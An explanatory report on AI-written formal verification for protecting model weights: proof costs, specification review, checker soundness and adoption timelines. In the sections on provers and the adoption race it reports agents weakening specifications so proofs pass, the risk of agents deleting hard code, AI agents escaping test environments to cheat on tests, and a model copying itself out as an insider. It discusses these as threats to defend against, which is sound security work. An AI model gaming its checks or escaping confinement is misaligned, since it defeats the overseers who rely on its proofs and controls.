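1. Ordinary software tools compile the library and its harness into one RISC-V program. They add checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory incorrectly.
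2. Another tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes. It generates the claim that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library. The tool then generates a new claim about the corrected program, and Claude proves that instead.

An agent could abuse the last step by deleting the difficult code. The study therefore penalised changes to the library, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and kept a log of every change for auditing.

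Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, a size fuzzers are unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are, in total, a thousand times as long as the seL4 proof in Heiser's table. But length is a poor measure of the work involved. When an agent translated the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, the Lean version was about half as long as the original.

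OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The agents on xv6 wrote about 145 lines per instruction. Much of the difference probably comes from what was proved, since it is easier to show that a single-threaded program does not crash than to show that a multicore kernel behaves correctly.

### What the cheap proofs leave out

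The 64 MB limit is a setting that a developer can raise by regenerating the claim and repeating the proof. The current limit would not prevent a proof about a loader that decrypts weights in 16 MiB chunks, as long as each test covered only a few chunks.

The restriction to RISC-V matters more, because AI servers use x86 or Arm processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. They also used AI models, guided by human experts. Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, so proofs about x86 software may cost more.

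The study's models also cover only single-threaded programs. An output gate could be single-threaded, but an isolation layer for a server with more than 100 cores could not.

Lim and colleagues mainly object to the specifications. A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the theorem covers only that order. They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads from a stream. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and an agent could prove that this sequence never crashes. But if a program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, the second runs 16 bytes past the end. If the program handles keys, that read could expose one.

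Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted order of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length and data that persists between calls. The cost of the existing proofs is therefore a poor guide to the cost of verifying a whole library. Lim and colleagues also list the token cost of writing proofs among the things that must improve before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing.

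As with NVIDIA's firmware, a proof that a program never crashes does not show that it keeps secrets. But agents can also prove stronger properties when a good specification exists. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the zlib compression format.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Developers have to do more proof work whenever the software changes. The xv6 proof is especially sensitive to changes because adding one line of C can move functions to new addresses.

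Agents still repaired it quickly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the range was two minutes to 12.2 hours. The slowest update added a check to the code, so the agent had to revise the specification as well as the addresses. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

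Changes to the hardware model can also break proofs. Two of the three updates to the RISC-V description took less than two hours each. The third, which corrected the page-table error, took 10.9 hours.

Inference software changes much faster than xv6 did. The vLLM engine received about 7,500 code changes in a year, or 20 a day, compared with one xv6 update every four days. If repairing the proof after each change took 35 minutes, agents would need about 12 hours a day, which is feasible. Checking would be a tighter constraint, because building the whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine and 20 builds would take 27 hours. The Lean version builds about five times faster, and a developer could also check several changes at once.

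These figures are too optimistic for vLLM, which is much larger than xv6. Many changes to vLLM also add features, so they would resemble the slowest xv6 update more than the median one. It is better to keep such software outside the trusted code, as confinement does. Developers could then change vLLM every hour without touching the proof. For the same reason, SeKVM's proofs needed no changes to support a newer version of Linux.

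A loader and an output gate might need a new version once a month. Even if every proof repair took as long as the slowest one for xv6, the agents would need only about 150 hours a year. An urgent security fix would be harder to handle, because the developer would have to either run the new version before its proof was complete or leave the old one in service for another half a day.

Redesigning a component costs more than changing a few lines. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* lists reusing proofs across changing designs as an open problem. Lemmas tied too closely to one design do not help with the next, and very general ones save few tokens.

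### An estimate for 50,000 lines

Confined inference would need roughly 20,000 to 50,000 lines of trusted code. The table applies the verification costs of seL4 and xv6 to the upper figure.

| Basis | Cost per line | Cost of 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's life-cycle cost | $400 | $20 million |
| xv6, subscriptions only | $0.45 | $23,000 |
| xv6, subscriptions and researchers' time | $21 | $1.1 million |
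| xv6, illustrative token prices and researchers' time | $36 | $1.8 million |

For 20,000 lines, the first two estimates would be $8 million and $9,000. Neither is a forecast.

The seL4 figure is probably too high for a project starting now. It dates from when people wrote the proofs by hand, and it includes the cost of designing and writing the kernel. Part of the 50,000 lines would also be cryptography, for which verified code is already available. But an AI server also needs proofs about multiple cores and DMA, which the seL4 figure does not cover.

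The $23,000 is certainly too low, because it leaves out the cost of labor. The other two xv6 estimates include labor but still scale cost in proportion to the number of lines. The real cost could rise faster, because a larger system has more components that can interfere with each other. Those two estimates also leave out the secrecy theorem and the extra hardware models that a weight server would need. There is no good basis for pricing this work, since even the seL4 team had only early results towards predicting proof effort after years of collecting data on its own project.

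Better models could lower the cost again, and different teams may be able to verify parts of a larger system at the same time.

A frontier developer could afford any of these sums. Even $20 million is about a quarter of what RAND says OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. Time and expertise are more likely to limit the work. At the xv6 pace, two people would need more than two years for 50,000 lines. At seL4's pace, verifying them would take 70 to 115 person-years.

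A developer could get a better estimate by verifying the output gate first. If the gate had 2,000 lines, verifying it would cost about $70,000 at the highest xv6 rate, and the developer would learn how much a proof of secrecy adds to the cost.

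## What must people still check when machines write the proofs?

Nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines of the proof about the xv6 kernel. People still have to read the statement the agents proved and every definition it uses, and check that the statement describes the program their servers run. For xv6, that means reading about 26,000 lines, nearly four times as many as the kernel has.

### Why an unread proof can be safe

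If a language model writes a faulty proof, whether by mistake or to deceive, the checker rejects it, and the developer loses only some time and computing.

No software can test a specification in this way, because the developer's intent exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls whether a specification matches its purpose "entirely separate" from whether a program meets the specification. If nobody reads the specification, every check can miss a mistake in it.

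Suppose an agent proves the first condition of the candidate specification, that the weights affect what an outside observer sees only through the gate. The formula is correct, but the definition of V, which may be several files away, could still be wrong. V should contain everything the observer sees. If it contains only the text console and the disks, a server that sent the whole weight file through a second network card would still satisfy the theorem.

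Omissions can be even harder to spot. The xv6 hardware model has no network card, so no theorem about that model can cover network traffic. Someone could check every line of the model, find no errors, and still not notice that the network card is missing.

A theorem can also be useless because its assumptions are never true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate a false claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem therefore applied to no cases, which made it true and provable.

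The xv6 project had a similar problem. At one stage, its crash-recovery theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so the theorem did not cover recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

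### How much there is to read

Rocq can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on, leaving out those used only in the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used this feature to measure what the statement of their theorem about the console depends on.

| Part of the statement | Lines |
|---|---|
| Official RISC-V processor description, translated into Rocq | 21,212 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
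| Devices | 1,797 |
| Initial disk image | 37 |
| Permitted console behaviour | 1,591 |

The last four rows add up to 4,627 lines, about 70% of the kernel's 6,657 lines of source code. Adding the processor description brings the total to 25,839 lines, or 1.6% of the length of the proof. The Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues depend on a similar number, about 26,000.

At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need about six and a half working weeks to read everything in the table, and eight years to read the whole proof. Much of the reading can be shared, because every project that targets the same processor can use the same description of it, which gives many people a reason to examine that description. The 1,591 lines specific to this theorem would take about two days to read.

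The choice of theorem also affects how much people must read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved a more general theorem about the kernel's invariants. Its statement depends on 6,660 lines besides the processor description, partly because it uses concepts from the logic in which they wrote the proof. The console theorem is only about bytes going in and out. A developer should similarly state weight secrecy in terms of what leaves the machine, so that reviewers don't have to understand the kernel's invariants.

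### The proof checker and its axioms

People can safely skip reading a proof only if the checker works, and checkers have had soundness bugs, which let someone prove a false statement. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. An honest user is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but an AI system that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

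Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) shows how this can happen with a different kind of proof. Google had published cryptographic evidence that it had efficient quantum circuits for breaking encryption, without revealing the circuits. Trail of Bits, a security company, then produced evidence for a circuit that appeared to be better. It supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations, while Google's circuits needed more than two million. Google's checking code accepted this evidence until Google patched the code.

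The main defence is to check the same proof with several independent programs. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a reference checker in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. A false proof would have to pass all of them. The checkers could still share a mistake if their developers misunderstood the same rule.

Repeating the proof in a different proof assistant gives stronger protection. An agent translated the entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, so a flaw in Rocq's checker alone could no longer undermine the result. The translation also exposed an error in the Lean version of the processor description. In the original, "A and B" evaluates B only if A is true, but the Lean version always evaluated B, so any changes B made to the machine took effect even when A was false.

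Reviewers must also check the axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, because a single false axiom can make every statement provable. The xv6 theorem uses three. One is the standard principle that two functions are equal if they always give the same results for the same inputs, and the other two concern how the processor reserves memory. Listing them takes 17 minutes of the 81-minute build.

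Hickey allows only Lean's three standard axioms. He also bans `native_decide`, which makes Lean accept the result of running compiled code. Using it would mean also trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, and kirancodes found a buffer overflow in that runtime.

### Is the theorem about the program that runs?

A Python script copies the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel into a Rocq file. If the script made an error, the theorem would be about a slightly different kernel. A developer could check for this with a second script that rebuilds the binary from the Rocq file and compares it with the original.

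Leip argues that proving properties of the binary greatly reduces what people must trust, because the compiler no longer matters and the formal model can be smaller. Keles agrees that this helps but considers it a small part of the problem, since someone still has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux processes.

Letting a language model read the source code and write its own model of the program is much riskier than translating the code mechanically. Tolmach and Klaus report that a research team asked Claude for a specification of the consensus protocol in Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the protocol's original paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real program. Tolmach and Klaus prefer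 mechanical translation because correcting one faulty rule fixes the translation of every program that uses it.

Attestation has to show that the server is running the binary the theorem covers, so the key-release service should accept only that exact binary. Rebuilding the same source with a newer compiler may produce a different binary, which needs its own proof. The xv6 theorem also assumes that the kernel is already in the right place in memory, so the firmware that loads it remains in the TCB.

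### Provers that only want acceptance

Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Early in the xv6 project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents weakened specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes until the proofs established nothing useful. The researchers moved the specifications into separate files to make it clear what agents were allowed to edit.

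AlphaProof Code enforces this separation by using different agents for specifications and proofs. When a theorem has an established statement, a program called a comparator can check that nobody has altered that statement. When Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the agents' statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Weight secrecy has no standard statement, so people would have to write and approve one first.

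A good way to test a specification is to break the software deliberately. A developer could alter the server so that the inference engine can use a network card directly, then ask the agents to prove the same theorem. If they succeed, the specification is missing something important. Failure is inconclusive because they may have run out of time, so it is better to ask for a proof that the altered server violates the specification. AlphaProof Code did this with old bugs in Signal. This method tests only for leaks that somebody has thought of.

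Hickey also requires a restatement of each specification in simpler terms. The checker confirms that the original theorem implies the simpler one, so a reader may underestimate what the agents proved but cannot overestimate it. For a weight server, one restatement might be:

*If the output gate is closed and the engine tries to send the first byte of the weights to the network card, the outgoing packets are the same whatever that byte is.*

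This restatement would be false on the server with the second network card. The theorem would still be true with the faulty definition of V, so it could not imply the restatement. The agents could not finish the proof, which would give the developer a reason to look at V again.

Hickey's other rules forbid agents from weakening a statement to make a proof work and recommend that a second agent verify each result. Over two weeks, his numbered log of errors caught this way reached 256, including claims broader than the evidence supported. He reports that no incorrect proof got through. But he is a formal-methods specialist, and this was a single project, so other developers may not do as well.

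Language models can help review specifications, but they are not reliable enough to replace people. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, models used to judge AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the faults.

### Has the bottleneck only moved?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. The xv6 project supports this. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because each change could affect many other files. When the researchers began proving what would appear on the console, they found their system-call specifications were too weak and had to strengthen them repeatedly, which took roughly an hour each time.

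Keles is more concerned about the number of proofs. People trusted early systems such as seL4 partly because their developers had reputations to protect and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps 1,000. Experts cannot give each new project the same attention.

Hickey sees the remaining work as a large improvement, since reviewers only have to confirm that the proof passed the checker and that the statement is the intended one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also count not having to inspect the agents' proofs as a benefit.

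There is good evidence that reading the code is not an adequate alternative to proof. Students and teachers had worked with xv6's source code for years, yet the proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel. Reading specifications is not reliable either, since only a failed proof revealed the page-table error in the official RISC-V model. Writing proofs therefore tests parts of a specification as well as the program, although it would not reveal that a specification had wrongly left the network out of what an observer can see.

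Hickey's view seems more persuasive for protecting weights. Keles's concern about numbers applies mainly to the thousands of ordinary programs that people may soon call verified. A frontier developer would have only a few trusted components that rarely change, and could pay several experts to spend weeks on their specifications. The developer should start with an output gate on a dedicated machine, because the hardware model would need to cover little more than one processor core and two network cards. A model of a full GPU server would take far longer to review, and nobody has published one.

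## Will AI developers adopt verified systems before attackers' AI matures?

AI developers will probably not adopt a complete verified inference server before attackers' AI matures. In May 2026, a language model could already turn known flaws in major software into working attacks, while the SL5 task force aims to have its defences ready only in 2028 or 2029. No AI developer appears to have announced a verified system for serving weights. A verified output gate or key-release service could arrive much sooner, because neither needs a GPU.

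### The argument for adoption

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a general case for AI-written proofs. Applied to weights, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI finds and exploits flaws faster than people can patch them.
2. A proof removes whole classes of flaw, including flaws that nobody has found.
3. AI has made proofs cheap.
4. AI developers should therefore verify the code that guards their weights.

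Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results up to May 22, 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
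| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The firms confirmed 90.8% of the findings they reviewed, but those were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,000 could be much lower. Of the 27 flaws that received public identifiers, the model rated eight as critical, but only one of those kept that rating after review. In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged findings because many reports were duplicates.

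Even so, maintainers had fixed only about 6% of the reported flaws. Some reports were probably too recent for a fix, but Anthropic had also confirmed flaws that it had not reported because it and its partners lacked people to review them. Attackers need reviewers less, since they can try an exploit and see whether it works.

Well-staffed projects can keep up better. According to Galois, Mozilla used Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this result alarming, but the result shows that defenders can use the same models to patch much faster.

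A frontier AI developer has skilled engineers and can use its newest models before anyone else, so it resembles Mozilla more than a volunteer project. But it depends on software that other people maintain. Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 32.4 million lines would contain between 32,000 and 97,000 bugs. An attacker may need only one exploitable bug, although most are probably not exploitable and no server runs all of that code.

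### Turning flaws into attacks

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's models on two academic benchmarks. The table also includes Anthropic's own Firefox test, as described by Help Net Security.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 0 | 21 |
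| ExploitGym: 898 flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox: 250 attempts on 50 flaws in its JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |

A success means the model ran code of its choosing on the target. All three tests gave the models known flaws. ExploitGym ran with some standard protections switched off, and the Firefox test removed the browser's sandbox. None of the tests involved a weight server or a verified kernel.

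Attacks on known flaws still matter. ExploitBench gave the model the patch for each V8 flaw, and an attacker also has the patch once an open-source project publishes it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned one known Linux kernel flaw into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. A developer who takes a week to install a kernel update could therefore be exposed for most of that week. Confidential computing adds a step to each update, because the key-release service has to approve the new software image.

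Newer models are probably better at this. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, by a former NSA chief AI officer, described ten weeks of reports about AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking outside systems to cheat on tests. By December, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

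The agents' escapes also suggest that the attacker inside a weight server could be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and they expect defences against state attackers to largely work against it too. A confinement proof that holds for any inference software would cover both threats.

The first premise therefore holds for much of the open-source software on an AI server, but less clearly for a small program the developer maintains itself.

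### What a proof changes in a race

A patch helps only until someone finds the next flaw, so its value falls as attackers' models improve. A proof about an output gate does not lose value in this way, because if the gate meets its specification on every input, a better model cannot find an input on which it fails.

Galois goes too far in calling proving a system correct "the last patch you need". A stronger AI model can still look for mistakes in the specification, the hardware model and the unverified code around the gate, where people found most of the published bugs in verified systems. So the second premise is true of the verified component but not of the whole server.

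### Could the proofs be ready in time?

Proofs about a small kernel have become cheap, at perhaps $20 to $40 a line, but the time needed for a larger system is uncertain. A Strange Attractor argues from limited data that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. If a reference program of L lines took P person-years, a program of n lines would take

P × (n / L)² person-years.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program as long as the xv6 kernel would take about nine person-years. Two people verified xv6 with AI agents in 102 days, or about 0.56 person-years if they worked full time. That is about 16 times faster, although the two projects proved different theorems. A Strange Attractor had described a speed-up of three to ten times as most plausible over the next few years.

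The table applies xv6's pace to the code that confined inference might need.

| Code to verify | If effort grows in proportion to length | If effort grows with the square of length |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 lines as one program | 4 person-years | 32 person-years |
| Five separate programs of 10,000 lines | 4 person-years | 6 person-years |

If the square rule is right, splitting the trusted code into separately verified parts saves about four-fifths of the work. These figures exclude the secrecy theorem, the extra hardware models and the proof that the parts work together. Before those additions, a 2,000-line output gate would take two person-months or less under either rule.

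A shortage of formal-methods experts could also slow adoption. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes a research fellowship to train more of them quickly. Hickey is more optimistic and argues that machine-checked proof is now essential to productivity because it makes AI-speed development usable. But he is a specialist, and he doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

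### What developers have announced

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is the nearest thing to a verified weight server. InfoQ describes it as the first formally verified hypervisor isolation in a major public cloud. Its proofs don't yet cover the code that manages devices such as GPUs, but Saidi says AWS will extend them to every major part of the engine that affects security and maintain them as it adds features.

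Anthropic has reportedly adopted upload limits. In a 2025 paper that did not announce a product, Anthropic and Pattern Labs note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing in their clouds. Both protections are useful, but neither requires a proof about the software.

Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief by name for contributing to the SL5 draft, but add that this does not mean the two endorse everything in it. Taking part did not commit either company to the standard.

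AI developers can produce the right kind of proofs. Anthropic has helped to verify properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind has verified parts of Signal, though both were working on other people's software. An output gate would be smaller than many of those programs, but its specification would be harder to write.

### Hardware that takes years to change

Much of the software that controls a GPU is closed-source, so only the chip maker can verify it. Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator itself to decide which of its memory the host can read, even if an attacker controls the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs instead depend on the main processor's protected area for this.

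Such features take years to develop, and a chip maker has to design them in before it sends a chip for manufacture. A developer who waits until the chip is on sale won't get them until a later generation. The draft standard therefore concentrates on work with long lead times. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and hardware already exist.

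Thiergart and colleagues suggest a workaround that does not need the chip maker's help. The developer would combine many GPU operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This would address the misuse of legitimate GPU programs seen in the GIFT experiments, but it would make the software more complicated to build.

### Customers and researchers need access

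The network in the SL5 draft has no connection to the outside world. It supports training, research and use of the model inside the company, but not a public service. A developer who also sells access to the same model would need a second copy of the weights on a connected system, and a thief would target that copy.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed only to run models at SL5. They would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and formally verified protocols between separate parts of the system. RAND says developers could build them now with proven technology, although in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. But the software inside would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be limited. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so most commercial services would not run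 in them.

Researchers would face similar restrictions. Under the SL5 draft, training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings would take place in weight enclaves, which are isolated networks that hold the weights. All code would have to be tested and signed before running there. Someone who now edits a script and reruns it in minutes would have to wait for approval each time.

Each enclave would also have to be in a single building. Staff would move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning might still work if sites exchanged updates once a day.

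Isolation from customers and researchers is a much greater obstacle to adoption than frequent software changes or slower inference. Confinement keeps vLLM outside the proofs, so vLLM can change without requiring new proofs, and GIFT lost at most 10.7% of its throughput.

### Incentives and regulation

Good verified software has often attracted few users. *A Strange Attractor* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but most programs still use OpenSSL, partly because switching would mean rewriting the code that calls it. An output gate largely avoids this problem, because the AI developer also writes the programs that use it.

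The developer also has a stronger financial incentive to verify its code than the maintainers of a shared library, who pay for a proof that mostly benefits others. However, a stolen model could harm many people besides its owner, so a developer that considers only its own losses may still spend too little on verification.

Regulators have so far put little pressure on AI developers to adopt verified systems. June Andronick reports in the seL4 Summit programme (2026) that her three contributions on formal verification were accepted into the draft European security standard for operating systems. The standard supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products sold in the EU, so it would probably affect operating systems that developers buy more than servers they build for themselves. The seL4 Foundation says in an abstract that certification schemes and public policy are still resisting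 any meaningful requirement for formal verification.

### Faster steps

The table compares proofs with other measures. Dates for steps developers have not yet taken are rough estimates for a company starting now.

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outbound data | Fast copying of weights over the network | Slow copying, stolen keys, physical theft | Now |
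| AI bug hunting and fast patching | Use of flaws that defenders find first | Flaws that only the attacker finds | Now |
| Gate and key service in a memory-safe language | Most memory errors | Errors of logic and policy | Early 2027 (est.) |
| Verified gate and key service | Any departure from the specification | Wrong specifications, hardware attacks, insiders | Late 2027 (est.) |
| Verified isolation on a GPU server | Leaks around the gate by hostile inference software | GPU firmware, timing leaks | 2028 or later (est.) |
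| Accelerators that exclude the host | Theft by an attacker who controls the host | Flaws in the accelerator | 2029 or later (est.) |

A limit on outbound data is the best place to start. The hardware limit in the SL5 draft would work even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that this approach suits weights because an insider can't memorise a terabyte of numbers and pass it on, as they could with an idea.

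The limit would constrain the service, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data. A server could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into a summary. In AI research, the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could run it.

Because such a limit cannot protect a decryption key, the key-release service and the loader are also good early candidates for proofs.

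Rewriting these programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust would take less work than proving them correct. It could remove most memory errors, but the toy gate's overflow could remain, because Rust's default settings for release builds let a sum wrap around without warning. The rewrite would still be useful preparation for a proof. Saidi says Rust's strict rules about data ownership made some of the verification of AWS's isolation engine easier.

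### How experts rank the work

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July, draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance, confidential computing fourth, a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth and formal verification of security properties ninth. None of the three technical measures was among the six most cost-effective priorities, which included shared security resources, red-teaming standards and incident response plans.

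Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including one whose products relate to formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking also predates the Signal proofs of November, so some participants may have assumed that proofs were still very expensive.

Sceptics point out that few organisations have adopted formal methods despite decades of research. A reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical essay about much broader uses of proof, accepts that this history matters but argues that both the need and the technology are changing quickly, though it expects the transition to be very difficult. *A Strange Attractor* also expects organisational inertia to persist, and considers verification feasible only for projects well under 500,000 lines of code without a major effort to speed it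 up. The trusted code for confined inference is well below that limit.

Going by the published dates, attackers still have the advantage. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If the SL5 task force meets its target of 2028 or 2029, attackers will have had such models for between seven months and about three years before developers can reach SL5. For proofs to help during that period, a developer would have to start with the gate and the key service, without waiting for new chips.
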